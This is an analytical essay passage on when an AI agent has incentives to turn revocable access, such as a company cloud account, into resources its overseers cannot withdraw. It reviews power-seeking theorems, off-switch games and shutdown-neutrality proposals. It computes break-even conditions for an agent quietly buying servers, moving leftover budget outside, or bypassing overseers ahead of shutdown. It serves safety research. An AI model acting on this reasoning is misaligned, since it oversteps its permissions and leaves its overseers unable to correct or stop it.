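One of those conditions is that the agent treats its goal as settled. For Clark, this means the agent expects no benefit from being overruled, either as evidence about what its goal should be or as a way to catch its own mistakes. The break-even model makes the same assumption by counting lost access as worth nothing to the goal. If the coding agent expected the company to replace it with a better maintainer of the same software, a higher withdrawal rate could improve the result it expected. Clark accepts that the claim fails for agents that expect enough useful correction.

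The size of the loss depends on g. With a g of 0.99, a withdrawal rate of 1 percent removes about half the value of the access. With a g of 0.5, it removes about 1 percent. Clark acknowledges that the argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and that an agent with too short a planning horizon may never take the possibility of override into account.

A large loss does not always give the agent a reason to convert. If q is zero, a patient agent facing a 1 percent withdrawal rate still loses half the value of its access, but any substitute worth less than the access would leave it worse off. Clark makes the same distinction, calling the loss "a regret, not a plan" when no available action would help.

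One possible response Clark lists is "bypass", in which an agent arranges its work so that it no longer depends on anything people control. This amounts to converting all of its revocable access at once. The net benefit is the chance of success times the loss from override that the agent would avoid, minus the expected loss from provoking an intervention and the resources and effort needed to make the attempt and to replace what people used to supply. Clark does not say how large these quantities are.

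The break-even model gives values for some of them in the simplest case, where success is certain, the attempt uses no resources and nobody notices. With a g of 0.99 and a withdrawal rate of 1 percent, converting spares the agent a loss worth 49.75 months of access. Fully secure access would provide 100 months of usefulness, while resources with a yield of k provide 100 × k, so the agent loses 100(1 − k) months by supplying itself. The two losses are equal when k is 0.5025, the break-even yield calculated earlier. Clark also observes that the threat of a harsher response does little to deter an agent that has already left. The detection condition implies the same, because an agent that has converted almost everything has almost no access left for the company to withdraw.

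An agent must also compare bypass with the other responses Clark considers. It can comply and accept the risk, make itself indispensable, try to influence the people in charge, or try to remove their power. Suppose the coding agent could halve its withdrawal rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, by doing its job so well that the company had less reason to replace it. Its access would then be worth about 67 months instead of 50, and a permanent substitute with no decay would need a yield of 0.67 to match it. The server, with a yield of 0.6, is better than doing nothing but worse than earning this much trust, even before counting the risk of discovery. The break-even yield is therefore only a minimum, and an agent with better alternatives will require a higher yield before it converts.

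Clark also tested whether current AI systems can work out the argument from its premises. He gave eight language models from different developers the premises in neutral terms, including a settled goal, a standing human power to override, and no expected benefit from correction, and asked what followed. In the main experiment, the models concluded that possible intervention lowers the expected achievement of the goal in 76 of the 79 answers. In 60, they also concluded that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Six of the eight models completed the whole argument, without relying on what the goal was, in more than half of their answers.

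In an earlier pilot, three of the eight models had stopped before the last step. The pilot described the override as outside the agent's control, and they took this to mean that nothing the agent did could affect it. From that premise, they correctly concluded that the override would be a loss to the agent but gave it no incentive to act. A single AI model scored the answers, and the experiments measured reasoning from supplied premises, so the results don't show that any of the eight systems treats its own goals as settled or would act on the conclusion. They do make it harder to assume that an agent will fail to convert merely because it hasn't thought of the calculation.

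## Checking what the general theorems on power-seeking say

The break-even yield is the same for every goal, but the yield an agent actually gets depends on its goal. A server that is 60 percent as useful as a cloud account for one goal may be useless for another, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't finish the calculation.

Several researchers have tried to work out an agent's incentives without knowing its goal. They describe the agent's situation and ask which choice would best serve most of the goals it might have. If irrevocable resources served most goals better than revocable access, an assessor who did not know the agent's goal could still expect it to have an incentive to convert its access into such resources. Even then, the theorem would not be enough to predict what a real agent would do, because Thorstad's objection that usefulness does not imply pursuit would still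 apply.

### Resources that pay for themselves

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model. Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility depends only on how the universe ends up and is the sum of a separate score for each region.

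The central definition is of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that needs some resources along the way, causes no permanent loss of resources, and produces something new. For example, building solar panels takes a lot of energy, but the panels later generate at least that much.

Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but could get more resources out of it than it puts in (a "cheap lunch") and use them to do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

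In their smallest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in one region, which it doesn't care about. As long as the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent doesn't care about.

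Copying company documents to an outside machine is close to a "cheap lunch", an action that returns at least the resources it uses. The coding agent needs its login to make the copy, but it still has the login afterwards and has gained a file. An ideal agent in this model would make the copy if it were of any use and the company didn't react. Buying a server is different because the agent spends part of its budget and may never earn it back. The theorem covers cheap lunches, whereas most conversion exchanges one resource for another, often at a loss.

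The model also leaves out the risk of losing access, which makes such an exchange attractive. Every action has only one possible result, and any resource that the agent doesn't allocate stays in its pool. A modeller could add an account that closes at a known step, but not one with a one in ten chance of closing each month. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent always finds the best plan, however hard the search. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely.

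### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a setting that does include chance, the Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves it to a new state with known probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to maximize its total discounted reward.

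They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. With g as the discount factor, R(s) as the reward for being in state s, and V(s) as the largest discounted total the agent could collect starting from s, the definition is:

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − g)/g converts a discounted total into an average per step.

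Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can stay or move permanently to one other state, it takes the higher of two random rewards, so its POWER is 2/3. Shutdown has low POWER because the agent can never leave it.

These scores depend on which reward functions go into the average. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and list all the versions of it that come from rearranging which state gets which reward. In their theorems, "most" goals favour one option over another if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour the first option as favour the second.

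At least as many goals favour situation A as favour situation B if A's options contain a copy of B's. This means that relabelling the states turns the list of every pattern of future states the agent could bring about from B into part of the corresponding list for A. Swapping the rewards in the same way then turns each goal that favours B into a different goal that favours A. Turner and colleagues prove this result for POWER and, under slightly different conditions, for optimal choices.

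A similar theorem applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If such an agent could end up in any of several states, and only one of them is shutdown, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in one of the others. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, including reward functions unrelated to the game's usual score.

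Suppose the coding agent's cloud account would let it bring about any of ten lasting outcomes, and a server would let it bring about any of four others. If the company could never close the account, the account's options would contain a copy of the server's, and most goals would favour the account. If the company might close the account, each of its ten outcomes becomes a gamble, while the server's four remain certain. Relabelling states cannot turn a gamble into a certainty, so the account's options no longer contain a copy of the server's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to satisfy.

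The question has an answer in the extreme case where the agent cares only about its long-run average. If the company has a fixed chance of closing the account every month, and closure is permanent, the account will close eventually. The ten outcomes then add nothing to the agent's long-run average, because none of them lasts. The agent is choosing between the server's four outcomes and the single outcome that follows closure, so most goals favour the server, provided the agent couldn't buy it later. Consistent with this, the break-even yield falls towards zero as g approaches 1.

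POWER also counts options that an agent could never find. Turner and colleagues point out that someone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win. They suggest a variant of POWER that counts only the policies an agent would come up with. By that measure, a limited agent might have less power with a cloud account that offers hundreds of services than with one machine it knows how to use.

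### Agents that don't choose optimally

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to decision procedures with adjustable settings, such as the reward function used in training. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if every setting that leads it to choose A can be rearranged in n different ways to give n distinct settings that lead it to choose B. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A.

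In the simplified Pac-Man example, the player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Every utility function that ranks death highest has two rearranged versions that rank a fruit highest, so n is 2. The same reasoning covers some learning procedures, and even a procedure that picks an outcome at random, but not one that makes the same choice regardless of its settings.

Retargetability requires competence. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can train it to leave. Many reward functions will train a better explorer to leave. An agent that can't work out how to buy a server won't buy one whatever its goal, so an assessor can infer little from this about whether a more capable successor would buy one.

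In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar extended this work to agents whose goals come from training. They assumed that the agent ends up with some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and proved under simplifying assumptions that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their result concerns a choice between shutdown and continued operation. Turner and Tadepalli's general results still require one set of options to contain copies of another, and the account and the server do not meet that condition.

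### Leaving less to chance or keeping more choices

Gallow models a goal as a number attached to each complete way the world could turn out. He draws these numbers at random and assumes that they are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. A random goal is then equally likely to favour either of any two plans, because each goal that favours the first has an equally likely mirror image, with high and low values reversed, that favours the second.

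The agent becomes biased towards plans that leave less to chance once there are at least three plans and the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The less a plan leaves to chance, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Gallow measures how little a plan leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. A plan with one certain result scores 1, and a plan with two equally likely results scores about 0.71.

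The bias arises because a gamble's expected utility is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to be middling. The utility of a guaranteed outcome is more likely to be very high or very low, and a plan needs a very high utility to be the best of three. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the three plans have 38, 33 and 29 percent chances of being chosen.

He also finds a bias towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a new prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one plan takes the first prize, and all the others begin by waiting, so an agent with a random goal will probably wait.

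A bias towards choices that leave more options open is not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With most random goals, the agent would prefer to play, because more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

The two biases conflict when the agent chooses between access and ownership. More plans begin with keeping the cloud account, because the agent can do more with it. But each of those plans leaves more to chance, because the company may close the account before the agent finishes.

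In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of the same work, Gallow discusses this conflict with a commenter, who described an agent that could spend its early moves acquiring technology and resources and then use them for the rest of a long game. The commenter expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow replied that there were "two competing biases", because such plans are more numerous but less predictable, and that he had no idea which was stronger.

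The commenter also pointed out that the even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, while the question is usually about the first move. An agent may be as likely to prefer "keep the account and use it for task seven" as "buy the server and use it for task two", but if ten plans start with the account and four with the server, the odds for the first move needn't be even.

### When power cannot rank two options

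Tarsney asks to what extent situations can be ranked by power in general. He represents a situation as a decision tree and describes it by the lotteries available to the agent, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney assumes very little about the agent's goal. He assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, that no range of utility functions can be ruled out, and that the agent cares about something. He then compares four definitions of what it means for situation A to give more power than situation B.

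| Notion of power | A gives more power than B if | Choice between A and B for a random goal |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More likely A than B |
| Interiority | A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly A |
| Inclusion after relabelling | Swapping outcomes turns B's lotteries into some of A's | At least as likely A as B |
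| Interiority after relabelling | A extends the swapped version of B's range in every direction | More likely A than B |

Money, energy and computing power come closest to satisfying interiority because they help with almost anything, though Tarsney says that treating them this way idealises quite a bit. If interiority holds, every agent would also accept at least a small risk of a worse outcome to reach the more powerful situation.

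All four notions leave many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no better definition could rank every pair. In the case of four possible outcomes, his proof compares two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. Option B lets the agent choose one outcome to have a probability of one half, and the other three get one sixth each.

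An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest a utility of 1. It prefers option A, where it can get an expected utility of 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, to option B, where it can get only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers B, because it can get 1/2 there and only 1/3 from A. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose A or B therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common, and if we don't know the agent's goal, we don't know that either.

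The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that by its own standards, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most agents would then be tempted to seek power unless they already expected a very good result without it or the attempt had very serious drawbacks. In a world where even the strongest actors have rivals and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the theorems about what agents will do. The coding agent's server can do less than its cloud account, so it falls far short of absolute power.

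### A secure resource and the same resource at risk

The theorems do support a preference for the secure version of an otherwise identical resource. Suppose an agent can use an account to bring about any of ten outcomes, and a fixed outcome follows if the company withdraws the account. If the agent could also bring about that fixed outcome itself, for example by leaving the account idle, the secure version offers everything the revocable version does. The agent could imitate even the risk of withdrawal by rolling dice. By Tarsney's inclusion result, a random agent is more likely to choose the secure version, and the revocable version serves no goal better.

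The fixed outcome might be something that the agent couldn't bring about itself, such as the company giving the withdrawn account to a better programmer. The agent would then prefer the risk under a few goals. But that makes eleven outcomes, and when the agent's goal is random, the fixed one has at most a one in eleven chance of being the best. The agent therefore prefers the secure version or is indifferent under at least ten goals in eleven, whatever the chance of withdrawal.

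If the account has only one possible use, the same argument gives even odds that an agent with a random goal prefers security, which agrees with Gallow's result for two plans. Such an agent therefore tends to prefer security partly because it has several uses to choose from.

This reasoning treats work on an owned server and the same work on a rented one as the same outcome. Gallow would allow the agent to care about the difference for its own sake, since a complete description of the world includes how the work was done. If an agent might like or dislike ownership itself, and the rented server is unlikely to be withdrawn, the share of random goals that favour the owned server falls to barely more than half.

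### Four secure outcomes against ten revocable ones

Comparing a smaller secure resource with a larger revocable one is harder. Tarsney notes that if the utilities of outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can calculate how likely a random agent is to make any particular choice. He leaves such calculations to later work, but this comparison is simple enough to work out here.

Suppose the agent can choose the best of ten outcomes if it keeps its access, unless the company withdraws the access first. Withdrawal has an overall probability of W and leads to one fixed outcome. If the agent instead converts its access into resources that cannot be withdrawn, it can choose the best of four outcomes, and nobody can prevent it. All fifteen outcomes are different.

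The best of n independent uniform numbers has an average of n/(n + 1). The average values are therefore:

access: (1 − W) × 10/11 + W × 1/2

secure option: 4/5

The two options have the same average when W, the chance of withdrawal, is 4/15, or about 27 percent. Above that, the secure option has the higher average. A withdrawal rate of 2.6 percent a month would produce about a 27 percent chance over a year.

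An option can be worth more on average without being better under most goals. To find the share of goals under which the secure option is better, let X be the highest of the ten utilities and Z the utility of the fixed outcome. The access is then worth (1 − W)X + WZ. The chance that all four secure utilities fall below some number t is t⁴, so the share is 1 minus the average of [(1 − W)X + WZ]⁴.

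| Chance of withdrawal, W | Average value of access | Average value of secure option | Goals that favour the secure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.80 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 80% |

When the chance of withdrawal is between about 20 and 27 percent, the access has the higher average value, but the secure option is better for most goals. For some goals, none of the four secure outcomes is good, and converting would lose a lot of value. For a larger number, converting would gain a little. The large losses outweigh the small gains in the average, but their size doesn't affect the share of goals for which each option is better.

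Turner and colleagues give an example of the same gap. In a small environment with random rewards, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour under those reward functions.

The table also shows that which of Gallow's two biases is stronger depends on the chance of withdrawal. Having ten outcomes to choose from matters more when that chance is below about 20 percent, and certainty matters more when it is higher. This threshold depends on the assumption that utilities are independent and uniform.

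One kind of goal gives one of the same fifteen outcomes a utility of 1 and the others 0. There are fifteen such goals, assumed to be equally likely. Keeping the access is the better choice for eleven of them: the ten whose valuable outcome is available through the account, and the one whose valuable outcome follows withdrawal. This is true even if the chance of withdrawal is 99 percent.

Now suppose that five of the outcomes, chosen at random, are equally good and the other ten are worthless. The secure option usually includes at least one good outcome, so an agent that converts its access can usually be sure of success, while an agent that keeps its access usually risks a worthless outcome. Converting is better under about 58 percent of these goals, keeping the access is better under 15 percent, and the two are equally good under the rest. These percentages are the same even if the chance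 of withdrawal is only 1 percent.

Neither set of goals meets all of Tarsney's conditions, since each rules out most utility functions. But as in his own proof, one can meet the conditions while getting as close as one likes to either set. So for any chance of withdrawal between 0 and 100 percent, the way a random agent's goal came about can make it more likely to convert its access or more likely to keep it, and no general ranking by power can predict which it will choose.

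Counting options can also mislead if many of them are alike. Another commenter on Gallow's draft objects that his independence assumption is unrealistic, because an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. Suppose the ten outcomes available through the account form five pairs, and both outcomes in a pair always have the same utility. The access then offers the best of five utilities instead of ten, and the chance of withdrawal at which the averages are equal falls from 27 to 10 percent. If the secure outcomes resembled one another, that threshold would rise.

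Even a rough idea of the agent's goal can be more informative than any of these counts. Suppose the coding agent's only goal is to keep the billing software online, and a server can do that as well as the cloud account can. Then the account's other uses have no value to the agent, and any real risk that the account will be withdrawn makes the server the better choice.

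## Reasons an agent would leave its access revocable

Most agents will be more complicated than one that only wants to keep the billing software online. An agent may have other values that conflict with making its access irrevocable, or a goal it can finish long before anyone closes the account. It may take the closing of its account as a sign that it was doing something wrong. Its developers may also have trained it not to care how long it runs, or to accept control.

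### Competing values

Thorstad splits the usual argument about power-seeking into increasingly strong claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

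Goal Realization does not imply the other two, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require an agent to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or to value something else so highly that it outweighed that harm.

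This is a good reason to doubt that a typical agent would try to take over the world, but a much weaker motive is enough for an agent to turn revocable access into resources that cannot be withdrawn. An agent that moves $300 of leftover budget to an outside account only has to care about the money a little more than about the rule it breaks. It doesn't have to accept anyone's disempowerment.

The break-even model gives a rough idea of how strong the competing value must be. With a withdrawal rate of 1 percent a month, the agent in the earlier example gained about 2 percent of the value of its access, or about one month of access, by converting a tenth of that access into a server. Ignoring the risk of discovery, it will leave the access alone if it dislikes breaking its employer's rules more than it would dislike losing a month of access. At a withdrawal rate of 10 percent, the same exchange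 gains about five months, so the dislike has to be five times as strong. An agent needs only a small motive to make a small conversion, but a weak dislike of breaking the rules can also prevent it. The leftover $300 is worth at most 15 percent of a month of access, so a dislike equivalent to losing five days of access is enough to stop the agent from converting it.

A moral scruple helps only if the agent thinks it applies. Almost any agent trained on human writing will recognise that robbing a bank is wrong, but it may see prepaying for five years of hosting as good service.

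Thorstad also objects to the way the power-seeking theorems predict an agent's behaviour by counting the rearranged goals that favour an action. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed, since people do not acquire values by random rearrangement. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point against Krakovna and Kramar, who treat every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new, and Thorstad argues that today's leading models generalise similarly. That makes a well-trained agent less likely to convert its access into resources by theft. It gives less reason to expect the agent to avoid lawful purchases, which may resemble the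 work that developers rewarded more than the behaviour they discouraged.

The shutdown paper also distinguishes an agent's preferences before a request from its preferences after one. Thorstad's dog wants to eat an object it picks up on a walk, but drops it when he asks because it then prefers dropping it to eating it. An AI agent might similarly prefer to keep running but stop when asked, either because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would do harm or because it cares about respecting people's wishes.

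I think this is a good account of why many agents would obey a shutdown order, but conversion gets round it.

An agent can turn its access into lasting resources months before anyone asks for the access back. If it uses a company account to buy a server in March, and in June the company tells it to stop using the account, it can obey fully while the server keeps running. A willingness to stop on request protects the company only if the agent also respects requests it can foresee, or if the company has told it in advance not to buy things that outlast its access.

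### Goals that end

The first break-even calculation assumed a goal that goes on forever. Suppose instead that the goal lasts T months, that the agent doesn't discount within that time, and that the substitute never wears out. The substitute then provides kT months of use, while the access provides 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² and so on for T terms. Setting the two equal gives:

k* = (1 − (1 − h)^T) / (hT)

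| How long the goal lasts | k* if h is 1% a month | k* if h is 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 years | 0.75 | 0.17 |

If the withdrawal rate is 10 percent, a server with a yield of 0.6 is worth buying for a goal that lasts about a year. If the rate is 1 percent, the goal has to last more than nine years.

Developers could use this deliberately. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier proposal to write a time limit into an agent's utility function, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. But much useful work has no natural end. A company that needs its billing software maintained for years may not want an agent that stops caring about the software after a few months.

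An agent may prefer a resource that cannot be withdrawn even if a fixed amount of work would satisfy its goal. Suppose the coding agent wants to complete 500 hours of testing. The cloud account provides 100 hours a month and the server 60. With the account, the agent needs five months, and its chance of keeping access that long is 96 percent at a withdrawal rate of 1 percent and 66 percent at a rate of 10 percent. With the server, it is sure to finish in the ninth month. If it doesn't care when it finishes, it will choose the server even at the lower withdrawal rate, and it would still do so if the server were ten times slower.

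With a six-month deadline, the agent would make the opposite choice, because the server would have completed only 360 of the 500 hours by then. So the deadline protects the company more than the fixed amount of work does. Once the 500 hours are done, the agent has no further use for either machine, unless it tends to keep checking the results.

Retraining can also end a goal, so an agent that wants to protect its present goal might convert access into something that will keep serving that goal after the company has changed what the agent wants. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and not on ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Abandoning a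 goal does not violate means-rationality, because the agent no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve.

But if the coding agent lets the company retrain it, knowing that the billing software will then go offline, it chooses badly by the goal it has at the time. It still wants the software online when it makes that choice. Gallow also finds, contrary to the timing argument, that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even when they are random.

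An agent has a reason to protect its present goal if it judges later months by that goal, but not if it judges each month by whatever goal it has then. Means-rationality alone doesn't determine which kind of agent a developer will build. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an agent that expects to keep its goal can still have reason to acquire the means to achieve it.

The prospect of retraining affects which resources an agent would convert its access into. Suppose that each month the company has a 1 percent chance of withdrawing access and a 1 percent chance of giving the agent a different goal, and that g is 0.99. An agent that judges by its present goal expects its retrained successor to spend any cash on something else, so the break-even yield for cash, ignoring decay, rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A permanent hosting contract would keep serving the old goal whatever the successor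 wanted, so its break-even yield falls to 0.34.

### Uncertainty about what the company wants

A company that closes an agent's account often has a reason, and an agent that shares the company's goals may favor the closure. The break-even model leaves this out because it treats the closure as an accident.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

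Suppose a robot's action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the human knows which case is real, waiting has an expected value of 0.6, because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot therefore gains 0.4 by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

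The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. The robot should then bypass any human who errs more than 40 percent of the time. In this example, the highest rate of human error the robot will tolerate equals its own chance of being wrong, so a robot that is 99 percent sure it is right will bypass a human who errs more than 1 percent of the time. Bypassing the human is sometimes the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

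They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × P(C)

Here s is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its true value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if the human intervened at random. If s is zero, waiting never has an advantage, as in the break-even model.

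Later work keeps the emphasis on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers humans who may not always be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the human values. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

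Developers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an under-confident robot is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The loss could therefore be large for a coding agent, which has a great many actions available.

The value of converting revocable access into permanent resources depends on why companies close accounts. Suppose that using resources after a closure is worth −1 to the company if the closure corrected a mistake by the agent, and +1 if it was an accident, such as an expired payment card. An agent that wants what the company wants would gain from resources that survive closure only if more than half of closures were accidents. So an agent that expects to be mistaken fairly often has a reason to leave its access revocable.

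An agent could get around this reason in two ways. It could move the money out and ask the company before spending it. The agent would see no loss in this, since the company would still decide, but the company would then depend on the agent to ask. The agent might also expect to learn what the company wants in some other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A coding agent that can read customer complaints and company messages has many such sources, and an outside server would give it time to read them.

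### Neutrality about how long the agent runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents not to care when they shut down, even if their other goals are bad. The agent should have preferences between trajectories (whole runs from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. In this theory, an agent with no preference picks at random. To train this, developers reduce the reward when the agent repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before.

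Thornley proves that under some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything it values merely to change its chances of a longer or shorter run. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist shutdown. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip in the first step and has a 10 percent chance of surviving to make 2 more. If it resists, it makes none in the first step and has a 90 percent chance of making 2 in the second. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing gives 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent instead compares runs of equal length. In a short run it makes 1 paperclip if it allows shutdown and 0 if it resists, and in a long run it makes 3 if it allows shutdown and 2 if it resists, so it allows shutdown.

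This doesn't by itself remove the agent's reason to leave resources working after shutdown. Suppose the coding agent will run for either one month or two. It can do work worth 1 each month, or spend the first month arranging a hosting contract that will be worth 5 after the agent has gone. In a one-month run, ordinary work gives 1 and the contract gives 5. In a two-month run, ordinary work gives 2, while the contract and a second month of work give 6. The contract is better at both lengths and doesn't change the chance of either, so a neutral agent will arrange it.

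The example works only if the agent cares about what happens after shutdown. In Thornley's numerical examples, the agent values only what it produces while running, and an agent with that goal would gain nothing from the contract. But his condition allows almost any preferences between runs of equal length, so a developer who wants neutrality to discourage conversion would also need to give the agent a goal that covers only what happens before shutdown. That would be an odd goal for an agent that writes software for other people to use.

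Neutrality also doesn't address partial withdrawal, because the length of the run stays the same if the company cuts the budget but leaves the model running. If an agent knows it will run for exactly a year and has a 10 percent chance each month of losing its cloud account, its break-even yield is 0.60, as in the table above, whether or not it is neutral.

Neutrality can remove the agent's reaction to a threat of shutdown. Thornley extends the result to an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. In his example, the agent can either add $1 to the user's account now or invest, which adds $3 in the next step if it is still running. When the chance of early shutdown is 1 percent, both an ordinary agent and a neutral one invest. If that chance rose to 90 percent, the ordinary agent would expect only $0.30 from investing and would take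 the dollar. The neutral agent would still invest, assuming it values a dollar equally whether or not it is shut down early. By the same reasoning, news that the company was about to switch it off would not make it hurry to move money out.

Thornley discusses several cases that his main result doesn't cover. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the spot was convenient. An agent could similarly turn revocable access into irrevocable resources by accident. The agent might also create other agents to help it, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley expects exact copies of a neutral agent to be neutral too, and thinks developers could watch for an agent training non-neutral helpers more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

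The experiments so far are small. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in grids of up to five squares by five, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They scored the agents' neutrality on a scale where 1 would mean choosing equally often between an earlier and a later shutdown. In grids they had not seen before, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the training method. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96. The online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports that trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they shut down. Only coins collected before shutdown counted, so the experiments didn't test whether neutral agents leave things running after they shut down.

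Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of the grids, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button or a coin worth 4 after pressing it. A perfectly neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3, while an agent that always presses gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 rather than 100. Thornley replies that agents in the real world rarely choose between definite lengths, because almost every action leaves some chance of every length. In such cases, his theory has the agent choose the better investment without randomising.

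### Trained dispositions and written rules

Developers can also try to train the disposition they want directly. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude models should generally put not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of other aims when they conflict, during the current period of AI development. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code for its models requires them to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but Microsoft had not yet used its code that way when it published the draft.

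A rule that an agent must accept shutdown does not stop it from buying a server beforehand. A broader rule against undermining oversight could prohibit the purchase, but the agent has to judge whether the purchase undermines oversight, and it may decide that one within its budget does not.

Training may also fail to produce what the rules describe. Thornley notes that developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, developers can't easily check which lesson it learned, and the agent may start working against them during training. He still thinks that even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown is useful, because the agent then has more to lose by resisting. An aversion to conversion would help in the same way.

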